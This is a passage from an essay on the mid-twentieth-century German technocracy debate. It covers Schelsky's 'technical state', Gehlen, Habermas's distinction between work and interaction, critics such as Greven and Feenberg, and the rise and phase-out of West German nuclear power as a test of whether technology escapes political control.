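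The essay also weakens the claim that rule disappears. Schelsky argues that people can treat a social matter as purely technical only if they share a single will about it. A builder and a client usually do, or they settle the question by contract. A whole society can have a single will only if those at the top gain more power or the matter is removed from political dispute. Large-scale technical planning therefore tends to increase domination. According to Haring, Martin Greiffenhagen similarly held that people recognise a decision as objectively rational only where they already share values, and that modern societies are too divided for this.

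Schelsky did not withdraw the lecture, and in the essay he cites it for his definition of modern technology. The experts in the technical state still need to agree on what counts as a good result, even if, as he could have argued, that state is different because nobody in it works towards a final design. It is hard to see how they would reach agreement without the power or the depoliticisation that he describes in 1967.

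Schelsky called the technical state a "model" (p. 455). Haring takes him to mean an ideal type, Max Weber's term for a deliberately one-sided picture that helps a researcher see what is distinctive in a real case. On this reading, Schelsky did not claim that West Germany was already a technical state. He described the existing order as a "state of interest groups", in which experts still submitted rival reports and politicians could choose among them. Yet he also wrote that the change was transforming the foundations of "our" government, and believed political decisions were already becoming fewer while the state's powers grew. So he used the model partly as a forecast and partly as a diagnosis.

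### Three different things out of control

Gehlen argues that the production of knowledge and goods follows its own course. Freyer says this of the social order, and Schelsky of political decisions. These claims are logically independent, though readers often conflate them, perhaps because the three men were so close. A government can ban some inventions even if scientists and firms keep inventing things that nobody asked for. Similarly, a party or a dictator can run the secondary systems in which people may spend their whole lives.

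Freyer feared that, and here he and his pupil disagree. In *Herrschaft und Planung* ("Domination and Planning", 1933) he had written that a condition without domination is "a utopia or an ideology". Friedrich Engels had promised that under communism the administration of things would replace government over people. Freyer remarked in 1955 that people are then subsumed under the things and the laws that govern them. Schelsky quoted the remark with approval in 1967. It applies fairly well to Schelsky's own technical state, where officials supposedly only operate an apparatus, but the people are part of that apparatus.

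They also differ in how much they regret the development, with Freyer regretting it most. According to Hungarian Conservative, he saw technology as part of a culture and its way of making sense of the world, so it could not be neutral. Gehlen had less reason for regret, since he thought technology was neutral and humanity depended on it. Schelsky is harder to place. He presented himself as an observer, but Haring finds a good deal of cultural pessimism in his picture, which she reads as a dystopia. She also notes that he blamed interest groups for obstructing solutions that would serve the common good. He was therefore judging the politics of his day by its efficiency, though he claimed only to record that efficiency had prevailed.

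### Is there one best solution?

The political scientist Greven (1987), in *"Technischer Staat" als Ideologie und Utopie*, rejects both the premise of the one best way and its transfer to politics. Against the premise, he draws on the philosophers of technology Hans Lenk and Günter Ropohl to argue that even simple technical problems have several solutions, and complex ones have many. To cross a river, engineers can propose a bridge, a tunnel or a ferry. The bridge may be cheapest to maintain, the tunnel may preserve the view, and the ferry may be ready soonest. Greven suspects that sociologists who believe in a single best solution confuse technical criteria with economic ones. What they call technically best is often just the most profitable option under existing conditions, and a change in wages or fuel prices can make a different solution "best".

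One could repair the premise by fixing the criterion in advance. Given a budget, a deadline and a required load, there may well be a best bridge. But somebody must first make a political decision about the budget, the deadline and the load.

Greven's other objection would hold even if engineers always agreed. Engineers can compare two machines by the energy each consumes because they all accept that measure, but people who disagree about abortion or taxes don't share one. Every society has to decide which values bind everyone and how to redistribute part of what it produces, and both decisions cause conflict as long as goods are scarce and convictions differ. Technology would have to remove the scarcity or the disagreement, and the defenders of the technical state do not explain how it could. Greven adds that Schelsky misdescribes the democracy that is supposedly lost. Democracy gives people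 with different interests and beliefs a chance to assert them against one another, and it never consisted in carrying out *one* will of the people.

His two main examples are weapons and the private car, and they are not equally good. He says material interests, not inherent requirements, drive the development of weapons, but he doesn't show this in detail. Schelsky's case is also strongest on weapons. A government that declines a more effective missile may find that its rival has built one, whatever either would have preferred. Still, this pressure comes from another government's decisions, and governments can negotiate. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences that both could have built.

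The car is the better example. Greven attributes its dominance to a mixture of social values and political decisions, including the enormous resources that governments provide for it. For example, West German governments set no general speed limit on the motorways for decades, while neighbouring countries with much the same cars did. Engineers on both sides of the border could estimate how much fuel and how many lives a limit would save, but governments could not work out from those estimates how much the pleasure of driving fast was worth.

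Greven also asked whether technical requirements would decide if the fast breeder reactor at Kalkar went into operation. The reactor was already complete when he spoke in 1986, but the government of North Rhine-Westphalia withheld the operating licence, and the federal government gave the project up in 1991. Cheap uranium had weakened the economic case by then, so political will was not the only cause. Still, the power station was finished and never produced power, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that technical requirements dictate the one best way.

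### Can a tendency save the model?

Schelsky could reply that such cases do not refute his model, because an ideal type is supposed to exaggerate and a model of a trend allows for many exceptions. Haring anticipates this reply when discussing her own counterexample, the strict limits that Germany placed on embryonic stem cell research for ethical reasons. She writes that Schelsky would probably call such restraint temporary and point out that the legislature has since relaxed the rules. *Schelskys Theorie des technischen Staates* (1987), a paper from the same congress as Greven's, defends the theory more modestly. It grants Schelsky's theses heuristic value because they draw attention to the effects of technical civilisation on people's motives and to changes in the state and its sovereignty. It also concedes that they do not directly indicate what new forms of social control would look like.

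The model survives most of the objections as a guide to what is worth investigating, but if it is meant to describe a tendency, it needs evidence that politics is shrinking, and Greven denies that there is any. Schelsky's main evidence was that governments ordered more and more expert reports, but this fits the opposite view equally well. Stammer observed in the same year that experts usually adapt to the aims of the group they work for and supply factual arguments for its demands. If each party has its own experts, more expertise can give the parties more to argue about. One also cannot simply extend the trend into the future. Freyer noted that nineteenth-century forecasts about industrial society had mostly failed, because its development took turns that nobody could have predicted from its early form.

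The appeal to a tendency fails as a defence of the thesis that political decisions disappear, because such decisions would remain even if the tendency were real and science reached the end that Schelsky imagined. Suppose planners could predict with certainty that a new motorway would save forty thousand commuters eleven minutes a day and that three hundred families would lose their homes. Nobody would dispute the facts, but the council would still have to decide whether to build. The conflicts over values and distribution that Greven describes would remain, so the technical state does not follow even from perfect science.

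Schelsky's circle, in which technical solutions create the next technical problems, is still partly right. A town that builds for the car gets suburbs whose residents can't easily reach work without one, and later councils have to provide junctions, car parks and ring roads. The constraint on those councils is real, but it came from an earlier decision, and they can loosen it, slowly and at some expense, by building a tram line.

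## Technocracy as ideology and the question of steering

Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher and sociologist in the Frankfurt School of neo-Marxist social theory, gave the best-known explanation of why political choices come to look like technical necessities. In *Technik und Wissenschaft als "Ideologie"?* (1968) ("Technology and Science as 'Ideology'?"), he examines the technocracy thesis, the claim that the inner logic of scientific and technical progress now determines what politics must do, and cites scholarly versions of it by Schelsky, Gehlen and the French sociologist Jacques Ellul. The same year he gave a shorter version as a lecture on the Yugoslav island of Korčula, published in English as *Some Conditions for Revolutionizing Late Capitalist Societies* (1968). He allowed the translation on condition that readers take its remarks on science and technology as a reply to Freyer, Schelsky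 and Gehlen.

### What Habermas takes from Gehlen

Habermas agrees with Gehlen more than one might expect, because in the essay he first argues against a thinker on the left, Herbert Marcuse. Marcuse, an older member of the Frankfurt School, held that interests in domination are built into machines, and that a free society might develop a different science and technology. Habermas replies that we can call modern technology the project of one particular society only if at least one alternative is conceivable, and he does not see one.

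Habermas relies here on Gehlen, who he thinks has shown convincingly (p. 488) that technology is bound up with purposive-rational action, which selects means for given ends and succeeds or fails by its results. He retells Gehlen's history, in which machines took over the work of the limbs first and that of the brain last. He argues that as long as people have to work to stay alive, they cannot replace this technology with a fundamentally different kind. He concludes that if technology is a project at all, it is a project of the human species.

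He adopts Gehlen's sequence but not the instinct that is supposed to drive it. He quotes Gehlen's law of a process that works behind people's backs in a footnote, but in his own text he writes only that technical development fits a pattern, *as if* the species had projected one function after another onto machines. This interpretation orders the history in retrospect. It requires no unconscious drive and gives no reason to think that people must take the next step.

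Habermas also describes something much like the superstructure, though he doesn't use the word. He writes on page 505 that large-scale industrial research joined science, technology and their commercial use into one system. Governments then added research contracts, mainly for military purposes, and the results flowed back into civilian production. But he dates this union to the late nineteenth century, and says that before then inventions came sporadically and modern science did little to speed up technical development. If he is right, the union has rather ordinary causes, such as company laboratories and defence budgets, and was less than a hundred years old when Gehlen described it.

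### Work and interaction

Habermas's main objection is that purposive-rational action is only one of two basic kinds of action. He calls it "work" and includes in it both the handling of things by technical rules and the choice between strategies. The other kind, "interaction", follows norms that at least two people understand and recognise, and that define what each can expect from the other. The two differ in what happens when somebody breaks a rule. A baker who forgets the yeast gets flat bread whatever anyone thinks, but one who sells short weight may profit unless other people enforce the norm.

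Every society needs both work and interaction. Subsystems such as the economy and the state apparatus, in which purposive-rational action predominates, are embedded in an institutional framework of norms. Habermas accordingly distinguishes two kinds of progress. Work becomes more rational when people extend their control over nature and social processes, and interaction does when they can discuss their norms publicly, without restriction and free from domination. One kind of progress does not bring about the other. A government can, for example, install a better system for assessing benefit claims without getting closer to knowing who deserves help.

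Even if Gehlen's history of technology were entirely correct, it would cover only work. If machines took over the whole circle of action, people would still have to decide how to live together. In the lecture, Habermas distinguishes technical questions, about the best means to given goals, from practical questions, about which norms of collective life to accept. Whether to build a motorway through a neighbourhood is a practical question in this sense, so even perfect forecasts would not settle it.

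The philosopher Axel Honneth later objected that factories and families both mix work and interaction, so one cannot assign work to the economy and interaction to the home. This is a fair criticism of how Habermas divides society, but it does not refute his argument against the technocrats, because showing that a decision will work does not show that it is right.

### Why necessity looks convincing

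Habermas also explains why so many people believed that politics had become technical. He argues that since the late nineteenth century, governments have had to intervene constantly to keep capitalist economies stable, so they can no longer justify the economic order as a fair exchange between free individuals. Instead they promise growth, job security and a minimum of welfare, and politics becomes largely a matter of preventing crises. Habermas quotes the sociologist Claus Offe on the "avoidance imperatives" that governments have to obey as new risks keep appearing.

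Experts can prevent crises without public discussion. Discussion may even get in their way, because citizens might ask why the economy has to be organised in a way that exposes it to these particular crises. The system therefore works best when people stay out of politics, and they need a reason to do so.

Habermas writes on page 506 that social interests still determine the direction, functions and speed of technical progress. But these interests have come to coincide with an interest in maintaining the system as a whole, and hardly anyone discusses private control of investment or the way governments distribute social benefits. Because these arrangements are taken as given, technical progress looks like the independent variable. Economic growth does depend on it, so the factual constraints seem to come from science and technology. Politicians can then cite these constraints to explain why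 voters should choose only between rival teams of administrators.

This account explains why the technocracy thesis is plausible as well as why it is wrong. A government that wants growth and takes the rest of the economic order for granted does have few options, so its policies appear necessary. Habermas treats Gehlen's *posthistoire* similarly. He suggests that history seems to have ended because welfare policy has made class conflict latent, not because people have exhausted every political idea.

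The account is weaker as a description of what people believed. Habermas concedes in a footnote that he knows of no empirical studies of how far this ideology had spread and has to extrapolate from other surveys. A belief can also be useful to those in power and still be true, so he needs the distinction between work and interaction to show that the thesis is false. Greven later offered a simpler explanation of the thesis's appeal. Officials protect their decisions from criticism by calling them objectively required, while most citizens, whom nobody consults, experience politics as something that happens to them. This could be true under almost any economic system.

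As Habermas describes them, the interests that steer technology no longer belong to any identifiable group. If they have merged with the survival of the whole system, it is hard to say who could decide to change course. This is close to Gehlen's view that everyone depends on an apparatus of which nobody has an overview. Habermas would answer that the obstacle is political and would give way if people started to discuss it. That may be right, but the only group he could name as likely to start was the protesting students and school pupils.

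Habermas also concedes on page 507 that the technocrats' aim of running society as a self-regulating system matched certain tendencies, though nobody had even begun to realise it. Authorities increasingly guided behaviour by external stimuli instead of shared norms, especially where people felt free, as voters, consumers and holidaymakers. In principle, Gehlen's series could have one more stage, in which people transfer purposive-rational action to society itself and become parts of their own machinery. As a sign of what might come, Habermas cites the futurologist Herman Kahn's 1967 list of probable inventions, which includes new methods of surveillance, mood-changing drugs and electronic stimulation of the brain. Habermas does not predict that such a society will arise or even claim that it is feasible.

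### The younger critics

Habermas was not Schelsky's only critic. Greven describes this opposition as the work of a young generation of left-wing social scientists, who turned the dispute into one about democratising a country they saw as stagnant and restoring its old order. Claus Koch and Dieter Senghaas collected many of the contributions in *Texte zur Technokratiediskussion* in 1970, and their publisher reissued it unchanged in 1971.

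Offe thought that governments trying to avoid crises give no priority to needs whose neglect does not endanger the system, so open conflict is most likely over those needs. This would explain why a country could have the most modern factories and weapons while its hospitals, schools and public transport stagnated. If technical progress followed a single inner logic, it should have modernised all of them.

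Senghaas, a peace researcher, took up the arms race, the case most favorable to Schelsky. In *Abschreckung und Frieden* ("Deterrence and Peace", 1969) he argued that each side armed less in response to the other than under pressure from its own military planners and industries. If so, even the pressure to arm that seems to come from foreign weapons is partly domestic.

Wolf-Dieter Narr criticised the systems theory then popular in political science. He objected that scholars who judge a system by whether it survives lose sight of whether it ought to survive. Frieder Naschold asked in *Organisation und Demokratie* (1969) how far large organisations can be democratic and concluded that participation need not make them less capable. This addresses a fear that the other critics mostly did not discuss, that technocracy may be undemocratic but is at least efficient.

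### Did Habermas concede too much?

Andrew Feenberg, a philosopher of technology and former student of Marcuse, thinks Habermas gave up too much in refuting Marcuse. In *Marcuse or Habermas*, Feenberg (1996) agrees that nobody needs a new science based on communion with nature. But he argues that Habermas, by following Gehlen, came to treat technology as neutral within its own sphere. Habermas can therefore object when administrators treat family life as a technical problem, but he has little to say about how engineers design an assembly line.

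Feenberg argues that design is political too, because engineers can choose among solutions that distribute power and money differently. Efficiency does not determine the choice, because it is the ratio of output to input, and somebody has to decide what counts as an input, as waste or as a hazard.

Feenberg's best historical example, in *Democratic Rationalization*, is the British debate on the Factory Bill of 1844. Opponents called shorter hours for women and children "fatal" to manufacturing. They treated child workers as a requirement of the machines, but this supposed requirement depended on the price of a child's labour. After legislators limited working hours and took children out of the factories, employers made work more intensive and children went to school. Those children later entered the factories with more skill and discipline, which engineers soon took for granted when they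 designed machines.

Feenberg's other example, the early bicycle, supports his argument less well. Nineteenth-century riders could choose between a fast machine with a high front wheel and a safer one with two equal wheels. Following the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker, Feenberg argues that the two served different purposes, so the first was not merely a clumsy stage on the way to the second. But once the air-filled tyre made the safer bicycle fast as well, the high wheeler soon disappeared. People have the most room to choose between designs when each has an advantage over the other.

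Habermas could reply that he never denied that social interests influence technology. Feenberg himself quotes him on this and finds it hard to reconcile with the idea that technology is a project of the whole species, though he thinks the inconsistency can probably be resolved. Oraldi (2023) tries to resolve it in *Technology and Society in Habermas' Early Social Theory*, and also defends Gehlen's anthropology. People may have a general interest in controlling their surroundings even if particular groups shape the devices that serve it.

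Oraldi thinks Habermas's real mistake was to equate technology with technical rationality, the search for effective procedures. A procedure may be neutral, but people also live with the things they make and communicate through them. A telephone, for instance, is as much a place of interaction as an instrument. Oraldi also claims that weapons are political in every age because their users must divide the world into friends and enemies. This goes too far, since a hunter with a bow need not do so. But the basic point against Habermas seems right, and it is compatible with Gehlen's view that human beings will always depend on technology.

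### Four ways of escaping control

People who say that technology escapes human steering may mean that nobody planned it, that nobody can predict it, that stopping it would require large sacrifices, or that nobody can stop it. These claims are largely independent. For example, nobody planned the hula hoop craze or could have predicted it, and it ended on its own. A ballistic missile follows a planned and predictable path, but nobody can call it back after launch.

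Gehlen's observation that humanity never willed the development of technology shows only that the development was unplanned. His remark that events have become too large to survey implies that it is also unpredictable, and the general dependence on industry means that stopping it would do harm. To call it a law that any society would obey again under the same conditions, he needs the strongest claim, that nobody can stop it for long. His only support for that claim is his appeal to unconscious drives.

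Schelsky needs the strongest claim too. If a government can refuse the most effective means by accepting some loss, someone has to decide whether the loss is acceptable, and that is a political choice. He also needs unpredictability, because he says that nobody can foresee the problems that the next technical solution will create. But experts who cannot foresee the consequences of a solution can hardly know that it is the best one. He could reply that they know the best solution to today's problem, but then politicians have a reason to prefer a second-best solution that they can reverse.

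The American political theorist Langdon Winner explains the loss of control over technology without appealing to a law of history. *Autonomous Technology* (Winner, 1977), which grew out of the student unrest at Berkeley, says that people accepted the disruptions of technology as inevitable because nobody asked about other possibilities. Large systems have effects that nobody intended. They also need suppliers, trained staff and reliable markets, so those who run them reshape their surroundings to secure these. People also adjust their goals to the means they already have, which Winner calls "reverse adaptation". For example, a hospital that has bought an expensive scanner may start to look for patients to scan.

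All this requires only that technology be unplanned, unpredictable and disruptive to stop. Winner even proposes a kind of experimental Luddism, in which people disconnect technical systems for a time to find out what they depend on. This proposal assumes that people can switch off at least some of these systems.

### The German reactors

West German nuclear power is a good test of the claim that technology imposes itself, because governments both started and ended it. In 1955 the federal government created a ministry for atomic questions, with Franz Josef Strauss as its first minister. The Atomic Energy Act of 1959 listed the promotion of nuclear energy among its purposes. Electricity companies had cheap coal and hesitated, so the state had to push them into nuclear power by paying for research and taking over much of the financial risk of the first large plants.

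The language of necessity came later, in 1975, when Hans Filbinger, the premier of Baden-Württemberg, warned that the lights would start to go out by the end of the decade unless a reactor was built at Wyhl, a village on the Upper Rhine. Winegrowers, farmers and students occupied the site. The reactor was never built, and the predicted blackouts did not happen. Filbinger's warning closely fits Habermas's account of necessity as an excuse, but Habermas had expected only students and pupils to reopen such questions, and at Wyhl winegrowers did so too.

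The planners also misjudged how far nuclear power would grow. In the mid-1970s the federal government expected about 45,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 1985, but German reactors never supplied much more than half of that. Robert Jungk, a journalist and critic of nuclear power, warned in *Der Atomstaat* ("The Nuclear State", 1977) that the need to guard reactors and plutonium would produce a police state. In a 1980 essay that Oraldi discusses, Winner similarly argued that the atom bomb requires an authoritarian chain of command. The fear proved exaggerated, at least for power stations. West Germany policed the anti-nuclear protests heavily, but its citizens could still vote for a party that wanted to close the reactors.

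Closing Germany's nuclear reactors was slow and expensive. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens agreed on a phase-out with the power companies in 2000. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, then reversed that decision in 2011 after the Fukushima accident. In 2021 the state agreed to pay four companies about 2.4 billion euros in compensation. The war in Ukraine and the loss of Russian gas delayed the final closures by a few months, and operators shut down the last three reactors on 15 April 2023. France kept most of its reactors, although its engineers rely on the same physics.

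So Germany could stop nuclear power, though doing so was costly. This counts against Schelsky, because for more than twenty years no expert could tell the parties which choice was technically required. Some opponents of nuclear power had made his mistake in reverse, arguing that its risks were too immense and irreversible to be left to ordinary politics. Greven answered in 1987 that somebody has to decide such questions too. The waste, however, will remain whatever politicians decide, although they can argue about where to bury it.

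Gehlen's position is less damaged, because he can reply that Germany gave up one branch while science, technology and industry went on as before. Engineers and investors moved into other fields, and other countries continued to build reactors. The renewable energy law of 2000 is better evidence against him than the shutdown, because it changed what industry developed. It guaranteed producers of solar and wind power a fixed price for twenty years, which created a large market for solar panels and helped make them cheap around the world. But the law, too, redirected only one branch. It promised investors a return, and Chinese firms, with their own government's support, soon made most of the panels.
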